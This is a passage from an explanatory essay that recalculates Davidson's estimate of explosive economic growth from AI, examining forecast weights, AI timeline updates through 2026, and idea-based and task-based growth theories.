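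All four probabilities also assume that civilisation does not collapse, as Davidson confirmed in October 2021 in reply to a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum. If AI reshaped society in a way that unexpectedly prevented growth, he would count that as a bottleneck, so the 25% already covers it. To get an unconditional forecast, a reader would multiply the probability by the chance of avoiding collapse. If that chance were 90%, for example, 28% would become 25%.

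### Why the same report gives both 10% and 30%

The report's main text does not use the tree. Its 10% floor is the product of two lower bounds, as explained earlier. Someone who reads only the plain-language post could easily mistake this floor for Davidson's best guess.

| Calculation | AI arrives in time | Explosive growth follows | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor in the main text | more than 30% | more than one third | more than 10% |
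| Central estimate in the appendix | 45% | 60% | 27% |

The comparable central figure is 27% rather than 28%, because the two factors exclude explosive growth without such AI. Both factors are lower in the floor than in the central estimate, and multiplying them compounds the difference. The report's treatment of bottlenecks explains part of the gap in the second factor. In the main text, Davidson says only that the chance of a bottleneck preventing 30% growth is below 50%, while the appendix uses 25%. Combining a 50% chance with the tree's 80% would give a conditional probability of 40%, not far above one third.

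The 10% floor leaves a lot of room for error in any one input. With the rest of the tree unchanged, the total would drop below 10% only if the chance of a virtual worker by 2080 fell from 45% to below 14%, or if the conditional probability fell from 60% to below 20%. A sceptic who starts from different judgements could still reject the floor, since it is only the lowest probability Davidson himself is willing to give. Davidson is equally firm that exponential and sub-exponential growth each deserve more than 10%.

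### Where the hyperbolic trend enters

The tree has no branch for Roodman's model or Davidson's own growth multiplier model, and the calculation does not use the dates they predict. Davidson trusts models of this kind only if AI can replace human workers.

The long-run acceleration still affects the result indirectly, because it is one of his reasons for favouring idea-based theories, which explain it through the feedback between ideas and population. His confidence in those theories is the starting point for the 80% in the tree, so doubts about the ancient data matter only as far as they lower that figure. Cutting it to 60% would lower the final probability from 28% to 21%. In a simple mixture of Roodman's model and status-quo growth, moving 20 points of weight away from Roodman's model would lower the result by the full 20 points.

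Davidson's decision to disregard the curve when AI does not arrive has a much larger effect. If he had applied his growth multiplier model to that part of the tree, the probability there would have been about 51% by 2100 instead of 2%, and the total would have been 0.27 + 0.55 × 0.51, or 55%. Futures without virtual workers would have contributed just over half of that total, compared with about 4% of his actual figure.

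### How much each input matters

An input's slope is how many percentage points the final probability changes when that input rises by one point and the others stay fixed. The slopes follow from the formula for P and are not in Davidson's report.

| Input | Formula for the slope | Slope | Effect of a ten-point rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual worker by 2080 (a) | t × b − u | 0.58 | 5.8 points |
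| Tendency to drive explosive growth (t) | a × b | 0.34 | 3.4 points |
| No bottleneck (b) | a × t | 0.36 | 3.6 points |
| Explosive growth without such AI (u) | 1 − a | 0.55 | 5.5 points |

The slope of 0.58 for AI arrival is the difference between a 60% chance of explosive growth with virtual workers and a 2% chance without them. A forecaster who thinks AI would make little difference to growth would have a much smaller slope and could ignore most disagreements about when AI will arrive.

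The slope for the tendency, 0.34, is the chance that virtual workers arrive and that no bottleneck would stop them. More confidence in the growth theories has no effect if either condition fails. The slope for bottlenecks, 0.36, is the chance that virtual workers arrive and tend to cause explosive growth, because a bottleneck matters only in that case. The two slopes are almost equal because the probabilities assigned to the tendency and to the absence of a bottleneck, 80% and 75%, are almost equal.

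The slope for explosive growth without such AI is 0.55, the probability that virtual workers do not arrive in time. This is nearly as steep as the slope for AI arrival, but a ten-point rise would take the input from 2% to 12%, beyond the range Davidson considers reasonable. The probability of AI arrival could plausibly change by much more.

The first input, the probability of a virtual worker by 2080, may already have risen. In a later 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *How quickly AI could transform the world*, Davidson said that AI capable of taking control of society by 2070 seemed more likely to him than it had a year earlier. That is a different milestone, but his change of view suggests that he might also raise the first input. If it rose to 70%, the final probability would be 43%.

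The slopes for the tendency and for bottlenecks would then rise to 0.53 and 0.56, while the slope for explosive growth without virtual workers would fall to 0.30. The more confident a forecaster is that the AI will arrive, the more the result depends on their estimates of what would happen afterwards.

Davidson thinks his estimate might have been anywhere from 15% to 60% on a different day. The formula would give 15% if he lowered either the chance of a virtual worker to 22%, about half its published value, or the conditional probability of explosive growth to 31%.

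The upper figure of 60% is much harder to reach. If the conditional probability stayed at 60%, virtual workers would have to be certain to arrive by 2080. If the probability of their arrival stayed at 45%, the total would be only 46% even if explosive growth were certain to follow. Davidson would have to raise both probabilities. For instance, if he used his direct guess of 75% for the conditional probability, he would also need to put the chance of a virtual worker by 2080 at about 79%.

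## Weights on forecasts of when human-level AI arrives

The first input to Davidson's tree, the 45% chance of a virtual worker by 2080, is itself a weighted average. In his appendix, which Coefficient Giving still hosts, he put 0.7 of the weight on Ajeya Cotra's framework for forecasting AI from computing power, 0.15 on a survey of AI researchers, and 0.15 on a method of his own called semi-informative priors:

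0.7 × 50% + 0.15 × 45% + 0.15 × 15% = 44%

Davidson rounded the sum to 45%. All three forecasts date from 2021 or earlier and are now outdated as predictions, but their average still shows how much of the published 30% came from the choice of sources and how much from how he interpreted them.

### The three forecasts behind the 45%

Cotra's framework, known as bio anchors, estimates when developers will be able to afford the computation needed to train a transformative model. She based the amount needed on several biological quantities, or anchors, including the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime, the computation evolution performed in producing the brain, and the number of parameters in a brain or a genome. A 2023 review of AI forecasts by Epoch AI puts the requirement at between about 10^24 operations, at the low end of the lifetime anchor, and 10^52, at the high end of the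 evolution anchor. Cotra weighted the anchors to get a single distribution of requirements, then projected how much computation developers could buy each year as hardware became cheaper, algorithms improved and budgets grew. The probability of TAI by a given year is the share of the distribution that lies at or below the amount developers could afford by then.

Her best guess for 2080 was about 70%, with a low estimate of 40% and a high one of 90%. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, a 2022 forum post by Simon and Vasco, quotes her as saying that she could see herself settling anywhere from about 60% to 90% for the whole century. Davidson used 50%, closer to her low estimate than to her best guess, mainly because he put less weight than she did on "short horizon" paths, in which a model gets quick feedback on its performance and so needs less computation to train. He also suspected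 that explosive growth might require more capable AI than she assumed.

The survey asked AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Simon and Vasco read the answers as 49% by 2060 and 69% by 2100, which suggests something near 59% by 2080. Davidson uses a lower figure, 45%. He notes that the survey asked some participants about full automation instead, and that the change in wording significantly changed the answers. Because the survey has a weight of only 0.15, using 59% would have raised the final probability of explosive growth by about one percentage point.

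Semi-informative priors start from much less. Davidson asked what someone should believe who knew when AI research began, how much effort had gone into it, and that it had not yet produced a machine able to do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost. He treated research as a series of trials, each a failure so far, and generalised Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the next trial a chance of 1 in n + 2 after n failures. Laplace's rule implies that the very first trial had an even chance of success, which is absurd for AI. If the first trial instead had a probability p, the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is:

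m ÷ (n + m + 1/p − 1)

A simpler calculation than Davidson's own treats each calendar year since 1956 as one trial. By 2020 there had been 64 failures, and 60 trials remained before 2080. A first-trial probability of 1 in 300 gives a 14% chance of human-level AI by 2080, while 1 in 100 gives 27% and 1 in 1,000 gives 5%. Davidson's published estimate for 2080 was 15%, with a high of 30% and a low of 4%. The close match is partly luck, because his full method also uses trials measured in researcher-years and computation. Still, the example shows how strongly the forecast depends on a guess about the odds in 1956.

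### How the result changes with the source

The next table puts all the weight on one forecast at a time and leaves the rest of the tree unchanged. The results are recalculations that Open Philanthropy did not publish.

| All weight on | Virtual worker by 2080 | Explosive growth by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-informative priors, low | 4% | 4% |
| Semi-informative priors, best guess | 15% | 11% |
| Semi-informative priors, high | 30% | 19% |
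| Cotra's framework, low | 40% | 25% |
| Survey of AI researchers | 45% | 28% |
| Cotra's framework, as Davidson took it | 50% | 31% |
| Cotra's framework, best guess | 70% | 43% |
| Cotra's framework, high | 90% | 54% |

Putting all the weight on the priors would have given a probability close to Davidson's 10% floor, and putting it all on Cotra's best guess would have given one well above his central estimate. Varying this single input produces a full range of 4% to 54%, which is wider than the 15–60% range Davidson gave for his own changes of mind.

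The weights explain less of this range than one might expect. Davidson's figures for Cotra's framework and the survey are almost the same, so moving a tenth of the total weight from one to the other changes the result by only 0.3 percentage points. Moving a tenth from Cotra's framework to the priors lowers the result by two points. With his figures, equal weights on all three sources would have given about 23%, and any choice of weights would have given between 11% and 31%.

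His reading of Cotra's framework mattered more. If he had kept the weights but accepted her best guess of 70%, the chance of a virtual worker by 2080 would have been 58% and the final result 36%, about eight points higher. To lower the result by eight points through the weights alone, he would have had to move 0.4 of the total weight from her framework to the priors. The published weights don't show this adjustment because he made it before averaging.

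The priors may also not belong in an average at all, because by design they leave out what current systems can do. A forecaster would normally start with the priors and revise them in light of that evidence, which the other two forecasts already partly take into account. Davidson's weight of 0.15 makes most sense as a precaution in case he and everyone else had misread the evidence.

### How Epoch AI's staff weighted five models

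Epoch AI's 2023 review included a weighting exercise of its own. Eight members of staff weighted five models according to how likely each model's assumptions and method were to be essentially accurate. Two of the five were Cotra's framework and Davidson's priors. The other three need a short explanation:

- **Phase transitions** builds on Robin Hanson's history of growth modes. It estimates how many times the economy will double before the next mode begins, and needs a further assumption that AI will be the cause.
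- **The insights-based model** starts from a guess about the fraction of necessary discoveries that researchers have already made. It then assumes that discoveries continue at the steady pace seen since 1945.
- **Whole brain emulation** forecasts when people will be able to scan a human brain and run it on a computer. The date depends on whichever of hardware, funding, scanning and neuroscience arrives last.

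| Model | Average weight | TAI by 2050 | TAI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bio anchors (Cotra) | 0.50 | 47% | 78% |
| Semi-informative priors (Davidson) | 0.28 | 11% | 20% |
| Phase transitions | 0.16 | 8% | 21% |
| Insights-based model | 0.03 | 8% | 15% |
| Whole brain emulation | 0.03 | 25% | 88% |

Epoch AI left out Roodman's hyperbolic trend because his work contains no explicit forecast of when AI will arrive. The phase transitions model was therefore the only one included that used very long-run growth.

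The last column below shows the overall probability for 2100 implied by each person's published weights. It is calculated by multiplying each weight by the corresponding model's probability for 2100 and adding the results. Epoch AI did not publish these totals. Because of rounding, the weights in a few rows add up to slightly more or less than 1.

| Respondent | Bio anchors | Priors | Phase transitions | Insights | Emulation | TAI by 2100 |
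|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.02 | 66% |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 46% |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 68% |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 44% |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 33% |
| 6 | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 62% |
| 7 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 49% |
| 8 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 49% |

Eight colleagues who had read the same models therefore differed by up to 35 percentage points. They disagreed almost entirely about bio anchors, which they gave weights from 0.14 to 0.83. Bio anchors implied 78% by 2100, while the priors and the phase transitions model implied about 20%, so shifting 0.1 of the weight between them changes the combined probability by almost six points. The disagreement was about method. Bio anchors extrapolates the inputs to AI research in detail, whereas the priors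 and the phase transitions model rely on broad historical frequencies. Epoch AI reports that some of its staff weighted the two approaches equally and others preferred the more detailed one.

If someone used these probabilities, which range from 33% to 68%, as the first input to Davidson's tree, the probability of explosive growth would range from 21% to 41%. These results err on the high side because the tree requires AI by 2080, while the inputs are for 2100.

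At the published average weights, the same sum gives 51%, but Epoch AI's published aggregate is 54%. It did not add up the individual figures. It fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with two adjustable parameters, to the dates and probabilities known for each model, and then averaged the curves. A fitted curve need not pass through every point, which probably accounts for the difference. (The eight rows also average 0.52 for bio anchors, not the published 0.50, but correcting this would raise the sum by only a point.)

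Three points change the median date considerably because the aggregate climbs so slowly in the late twenty-first century. Epoch AI's curve reaches 50% in 2089, whereas a straight line between the plain sums for 2050 and 2100 reaches it in about 2098. Epoch AI warned that the aggregate dates were sensitive to the subjective weights, and "even more so to choice of aggregation methodology", and advised readers to be very skeptical of them.

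Another method is to take the weighted geometric mean of the odds, p ÷ (1 − p), and convert the result back to a probability. At the average weights, this gives 51% by 2100, the same as the plain sum, and 24% by 2050, compared with 29% for the plain sum. The 2100 figure depended much more on the weight given to bio anchors than on the choice between these two averages.

Epoch AI justified the plain average for models by treating each weight as the probability that one model's assumptions are correct. This works best if exactly one model can be right. But brain emulation is an additional route to transformative AI that could succeed or fail whichever of the other models is correct, so an average that treats it as an alternative to them tends to understate the total probability. Epoch AI's staff gave brain emulation so little weight that this makes little difference here.

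Forecasts by people gave much higher probabilities than the models did. Epoch AI combined five of these forecasts using the geometric mean of odds and got a probability of 88% by 2100, with a median of 2045. It gave the largest weight, 0.40, to Samotsvety, a team with a strong record in forecasting contests, and 0.23 to the forecasting site Metaculus. Epoch AI suggested that the forecasters were drawing on recent progress in machine learning that none of the explicit models captured. In Davidson's tree, an input of 54% would give 33%, and an input of 88% would give 53%. In 2023, the choice between models and forecasters therefore mattered as much as the division of weight among the models.

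### Whether Davidson discounts Cotra's forecast twice

The survey and the priors concern what AI can do, but Cotra defines transformative AI by its potential effect on the economy. It must be capable of raising world growth to 20–30% a year if people use it everywhere it would be profitable. Her 70% was already a probability that AI able to produce roughly explosive growth would exist by 2080. Davidson used it as evidence about virtual workers, then multiplied by 60% to allow for the chance that virtual workers would not cause explosive growth. If Cotra had already lowered her figure because of the same doubt, the tree includes that doubt twice.

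To show how much the result could change, a recalculation keeps Davidson's weights and his 50% for Cotra's framework, and changes only how the later steps apply to that part of the average.

| Later steps applied to Cotra's part of the average | Explosive growth by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Tendency to drive explosive growth (80%) and no bottleneck (75%), as in the tree | 27.5% |
| No bottleneck (75%) only | 33% |
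| Neither | 42% |

The bottom row goes too far, because a discount for bottlenecks is reasonable even on Cotra's definition. Her definition describes what would happen if people used the AI wherever it was profitable, and laws, public resistance or an unforeseen shortage could prevent that. Her growth threshold is also below 30%, and she does not require that growth to last ten years.

The case for dropping the 80% is stronger, but it depends on where her numbers came from. Her calculation estimates when developers could afford to train a model on the scale of a brain. It doesn't estimate output, so the claim that such a model would transform growth is an additional assumption. Someone who accepts her projections of computing power but doubts that assumption should apply Davidson's 80% in full. The overlap is therefore mostly in the definition, and it probably accounts for less than the five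 or six points between the first two rows.

Davidson's own adjustment may have introduced a further overlap by lowering the probability of AI's arrival because of a doubt about its consequences. One of his possible reasons for using 50% instead of 70% was that explosive growth might need more advanced AI than Cotra had in mind. He was not confident that a disembodied AI with human-level analytic and scientific skills would be enough.

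Forecasters can avoid the problem by estimating separately when human-level AI will arrive and how likely it is to cause explosive growth. In an Epoch AI podcast with Erdil from around spring 2025, Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, said he expected AI with the necessary capabilities in 10 to 15 years, perhaps sooner. He was only 70–80% sure that AI as good as humans at everything would raise growth above 30%, so his median date for such growth was 20 years away or slightly more. This 70–80% is close to the 75% that Davidson said he would have chosen directly.

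### Forecasts of AI progress in late 2026

Cotra soon revised the forecast to which Davidson gave the most weight. In a personal update in 2022, she put the probability of TAI at 60% by 2050 and 90% by 2077. If Davidson had used 90% for her part of the average and changed nothing else, the chance of a virtual worker by 2080 would have been 72% and the result would have been 44%.

Erdil, who had the longest timelines at Epoch AI, also shortened them, though more slowly. In November 2023 he expected AI that could do any remote job to be about 40 years away. By spring 2025 his estimate was 30 years. He had been too pessimistic about AI's progress in mathematics and, more importantly in his view, about the leading developers' revenue. Barnett asked why someone who always revised in the same direction should not make the full revision at once. Erdil replied that he had made too few revisions to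 infer a bias, and that models had improved far less at carrying out long plans than at mathematics.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote in March that her January forecasts already felt much too conservative. She had forecast AI models' time horizons, a measure developed by METR, the nonprofit AI evaluator where she now works. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The longest time horizon in January was about five hours, and her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

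By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that time horizons doubled every four months on METR's original chart. The updated chart adds much longer tasks, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially on it. The gains are greatest where a computer can check the answer, but two of the tests required judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

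Two weeks earlier, METR had published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. METR reported that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, according to METR.

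The estimate nevertheless changed other forecasts quickly. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, revises its timelines several times a year. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading developer would give up all its human software engineers before it gave up the AI. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become only slightly shorter.

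Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that, without a substantial deliberate slowdown, a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. METR's assessment was their largest single source of evidence. It surprised them because, in August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration from AI by November.

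The more capable AI in their forecast must meet at least as high a standard as Davidson's virtual worker. In 2021 Davidson gave the virtual worker a 45% chance of arriving by 2080, and they now give their more capable AI about the same chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Even if it had no chance of arriving between 2028 and 2080, a probability of 35–65% would be enough for Davidson's tree to produce a 22–40% probability of explosive growth.

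Other forecasters moved in the same direction, but less far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Barring a slowdown, Mowshowitz would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz also reports that Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

Several critics argue that time horizons are a poor guide to when human-level AI will arrive. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated horizons with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found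 that tasks taking a human 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as those taking 30. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

METR's estimate of how quickly AI time horizons double has proved more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long humans take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3.

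These objections matter far more for forecasts about 2027 than for forecasts with a deadline of 2080. A horizon 33 times too long is about five doublings too high, which means a delay of 20 months at one doubling every four months. Naam finds that horizons in real work are growing more slowly than the extrapolations, but even one doubling a year would close the gap in about five years. The relevant worry for Davidson's forecast is that some ability, such as research judgement, might remain out of reach for half a century.

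### Davidson's result with an updated forecast

None of these groups has published a probability for 2080, so any updated input is a judgement. A value of 95% is a reasonable reading of the late-2026 forecasts. Someone who gives AI of this kind a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 needs to expect only about a 4% chance a year after that, if it has not yet arrived, to reach 95% by 2080. With that value, and everything else in the tree as Davidson left it, the calculation becomes:

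P = 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.57 + 0.001 = 57%

Davidson has not published this recalculation or endorsed its input. The result is about twice his 2021 figure and near the top of the range he gave for his own changes of mind. The forecasts for 2027 define AI by its capabilities rather than its effect on growth, so multiplying by 60% avoids the double discounting problem that Cotra's definition raised.

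Using Erdil's more sceptical forecast lowers the tree's result from 57% to 44%. In spring 2025, Erdil estimated a median wait of 30 years for AI that can do any remote job, which implies about a 72% chance of arrival by 2080 if the chance is the same every year. Most of the drop comes from the long tail that this constant-chance assumption produces, and Erdil made the estimate before the evidence of 2026.

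Keeping some weight on the semi-informative priors also lowers the probability of explosive growth. With a weight of 0.15 on the priors, at Davidson's original 15%, and 0.85 on a forecast of 95%, the chance of AI by 2080 is 83% and the probability of explosive growth is 50%. The case for giving the priors that weight is weaker now than in 2021, because they leave out nearly everything that led other forecasters to raise their probabilities between 2020 and 2026. In the calendar-year example, updating from 2020 to 2026 lowers the probability of AI from 14% to 13%, since six more years have passed without success and fewer remain before 2080.

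A deliberate slowdown could make the 2027 forecasts wrong without changing the 2080 figure much. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and Mowshowitz thinks collective action by companies or governments is possible. But a pause would have to last for decades to have a large effect on the tree.

Raising the timing forecast further would add little. A forecast of 99% gives a result of 59%, and 100% gives 60%, which is Davidson's conditional probability.

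## Weights on theories of what drives growth

The 80% chance in Davidson's tree that AI robots would tend to cause explosive growth comes from his weights on theories of growth. He puts about 80% on idea-based models in general and about 75% on semi-endogenous models as the explanation of steady growth since 1900. More precisely, the 75% is his probability that population growth ultimately explains the steady rise in income per person. Some models outside the semi-endogenous family make the same claim, so the 75% is not strictly a portion of the 80%. The weight on idea-based models affects how likely explosive growth is with advanced AI, and the weight on semi-endogenous models affects how likely growth is to slow down without it.

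### How the 80% rose to 90% and fell back

Idea-based models treat research as the ultimate source of growth in income per person. In accumulation models, the main rivals, people become richer by building up machinery or skills. Davidson found that idea-based models give explosive growth for realistic parameter values once AI robots can replace every worker, so he used his 80% weight on them as his starting point.

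Davidson then raised the figure to 90% because several other models have the same implication. In Kenneth Arrow's 1962 model, workers become more productive as firms learn from using machinery. If machines could replace the workers, doubling the machinery would more than double output. Robert Lucas's 1988 model of skills also produces accelerating growth in this case, but if a fixed input such as land played a small role, the growth rate would rise only once. A 1962 model by Marvin Frankel produces no acceleration. Davidson gives these results less credence than those of idea-based models because accumulating capital has no obvious connection with AI.

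Finally, he lowered the figure to 80% in case none of the models can be trusted in an economy where capital replaces all human labour, because economists have only observed economies that need workers.

These steps imply a simple formula, which Davidson did not publish. Raising 80% to 90% amounts to giving explosive growth even odds under the remaining 20% of theories. Cutting 90% to 80% amounts to a one-in-nine chance that the models fail:

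(0.80 + 0.20 × 0.50) × 8/9 = 0.80

It is therefore a coincidence that the starting weight and the final probability are both 80%. If a reader disagrees with "the 80%", changing the final probability affects the result much more than changing the starting weight.

### Why the models explode when capital can replace labour

As in Roodman's example, doubling both capital and labour should double output if technology stays fixed. Today investment can buy more machines but not more people, so each additional machine adds less than the one before. If machines can do the work of people, investment can expand the whole workforce. Erdil and Besiroglu write output in such an economy as:

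Y = A·K^β

A is technology, K is the stock of capital, including AI workers, and β is the percentage by which output rises when K rises by 1%. If copying everything doubles output, β is 1. A fixed supply of land or energy would make it lower. Technology improves according to:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(−φ) · I^λ

Here I is investment in research, λ measures how much additional research helps, and φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The condition for accelerating growth follows from tracing what happens after a 1% rise in output, if people keep investing the same shares of it:

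1. The capital stock eventually rises by 1%, which raises output by β%.
2. Research investment also rises by 1%. Because ideas get harder to find, this eventually raises technology, and so output, by only λ/φ%.
3. Together, these changes raise output by a further β + λ/φ per cent.

If λ/φ + β is above 1, each round of investment produces a larger increase than the last, and growth accelerates. If the sum is below 1, the increases shrink and growth fades unless something else, such as a growing population, sustains it.

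Erdil and Besiroglu take λ/φ to be about 0.32, based on work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on the US economy, so any β above 0.68 is enough. If β were 0.9, each 1% rise in output would lead to a further 1.22% rise. A rough calculation that they did not publish shows why this does not happen now. If only machinery can accumulate, and capital's share of income, about 40%, stands in for β, then λ/φ + β is 0.72, which is below the required 1.

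The value of 0.32 already allows for steeply diminishing returns to research. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* quotes an estimate by Bloom and colleagues that US research productivity halves every 13 years. The country must therefore double its research effort in that time to keep growth constant.

Davidson defines φ differently from Erdil and Besiroglu. He writes the absolute increase in technology as δ·A^φ·L^λ, where δ is a constant and L is research labour. Dividing by A gives the growth rate and shows that his φ equals 1 minus theirs. Bloom's evidence gives a φ of −2.1 in Davidson's notation and 3.1 in theirs, so the ratio is 1 ÷ 3.1, or 0.32. The semi-endogenous formula given earlier follows Davidson's convention. The values given with it imply a ratio of 1 instead of 0.32, which would make acceleration much easier.

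Erdil and Besiroglu also show that explosive growth does not require new ideas. In a second model, technology is constant and investors build more AI workers. If hardware costs stay at recent levels and AI software is as efficient as the human brain, they estimate that an AI worker would cost about $15,000. Growth would then exceed 30% a year if the economy saved at least 20% of its output, a normal rate for a Western country. But if an AI worker cost ten times as much, by their formula the economy would have to save all its output to grow that fast.

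Other models without an ideas feedback loop give large but not explosive increases in growth. In a conservative version that Davidson analyses, a fixed input such as land accounts for a tenth of production, and full automation makes output grow nine times as fast as technology. If technology improved by 1% a year, output would grow by 9% a year. Results like this are a good reason to give theories outside the idea-based family roughly even odds.

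### The evidence for idea-based growth

The theory fits the end of the long acceleration well. Estimates of Davidson's φ vary from 0.5, fitted to ten thousand years of data, to about −2 for the twentieth-century United States. At both values, growth in the idea-based models he examined accelerates if more output leads to more people and settles at a steady rate if it does not. Falling birth rates are therefore enough to explain why growth stopped accelerating, even though ideas have become harder to find. Roodman's equations support this explanation less clearly. With the value he fitted to data since 10,000 BCE, growth should have kept accelerating even after birth rates fell, but with a value fitted only to data since 1000 CE, it should have levelled off, as it did. The change also happened only once, when much else was changing, which limits how much it can support the theory.

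Kremer's comparison of five isolated regions supports the link between people and ideas more directly, but it is of little use for estimating how much a modern laboratory would gain from a million more researchers.

Davidson treats twentieth-century growth as only weak evidence against semi-endogenous models. Income per person kept rising at a steady rate as population growth slowed, but two other trends could have hidden the effect of that slowdown. He cites estimates by John Fernald and Charles Jones that the growing share of people in research accounts for 58% of US growth since 1950, and better education for another 20%. Because of these trends, the steady growth is also only weak evidence for the models.

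Growth accounting gives some reason to favour theories in which growth comes mainly from ideas rather than accumulation. Economists estimate how much growth comes from additional machinery and skills, and call the remainder total factor productivity (TFP) growth. This remainder accounts for most growth, which is hard to explain if accumulation is the main cause. But it also includes better ways of organising work and anything else economists failed to measure, so its size does not show that research is the cause.

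Much of the 75% rests on a theoretical argument. Most models of steady growth work only if some quantity has an exact value. In Frankel's model, a worker's productivity has to rise exactly in proportion to the machinery available. If it rises slightly faster, growth increases without limit, and if it rises slightly more slowly, growth falls toward zero. The economist Robert Solow remarked that one would have to "believe in the tooth fairy" to expect such luck. Semi-endogenous models produce steady growth only if the population grows at a roughly constant rate, which it did for much of the last century. Pietro Peretto published a model in 2020 that may avoid the problem, because new firms continually spread research more thinly and stop growth from accelerating. It also implies that a ban on new firms would send output to infinity, which Davidson finds implausible. Judging models this way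 is reasonable, but it tests how natural their assumptions are more than how well they predict growth.

Institutional accounts are the most important rivals outside these two families. If property rights, patents and good government matter more than the number of people looking for ideas, adding AI researchers might achieve less. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this should lower confidence somewhat, though they still find the basic argument persuasive. Institutional and idea-based accounts also overlap: Charles Jones's idea-based model from 2001 fits the industrial revolution better when it includes institutions that reward invention. The argument from cheap AI workers does not depend on why growth began.

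On balance, the evidence justifies giving idea-based theories more than half the weight, but it is not precise enough to choose between 60% and 80%. The next question is what those theories imply if AI can do most but not all work.

### When some tasks still need people

In task-based models, production consists of many tasks, and doing more of one cannot fully make up for a shortage of another. Davidson relies most on such a model, by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, when he considers what level of AI would be enough for explosive growth. Automating a fixed set of tasks raises growth for a while. Growth stays high only if machines keep taking over the remaining tasks, and it falls back if some essential tasks always need people.

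In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) call the tasks that hold back production "weak links". They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks, or how easily more of one can make up for less of another, at 0.3. At any value below 1, total output stays finite even if output from some tasks is unlimited. At 0.3, if AI became infinitely productive at cognitive tasks that account for a third of US output, total output would rise by less than a fifth. This calculation assumes that displaced workers stay idle, so it understates the gain if they can move to other jobs.

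The paper then simulates two futures. In one, machines improve as they have across private business since 1950. In the other, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry.

| Assumption | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in computers |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in the medium term | 2.5% by 2075 | Almost 10% by 2040 |
| Machines eventually do every task | Growth explodes, but only after 2100 | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |
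| People's share of tasks shrinks towards zero | Growth rises very slowly towards 19% | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |
| People always do 3% of tasks | Growth eventually falls to a low rate | Growth eventually falls to a low rate |

In the historical part of their paper, Jones and Tonetti explain why the last few tasks matter so much. Most growth came from giving rapidly improving machines more tasks to do. They estimate that if US businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of TFP growth up to 2023 would have been lost, even if the machines already in use had kept improving.

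These results are preliminary and rest on an unusual measurement. The authors used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate which tasks in each industry were automated in each year, a step they call "heroic". They estimate that machines in private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. The computer-industry simulation also starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the starting rate in the private-business simulation.

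Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) criticises Jones and Tonetti's paper for placing automation too late. The fastest scenario discussed there, "Moore's Law Everywhere", has growth of 13% by 2040, while the blogger expects at least 30% by then. The disagreement is mainly about how soon machines will take over the remaining tasks, since growth also explodes in Jones and Tonetti's model once machines do everything.

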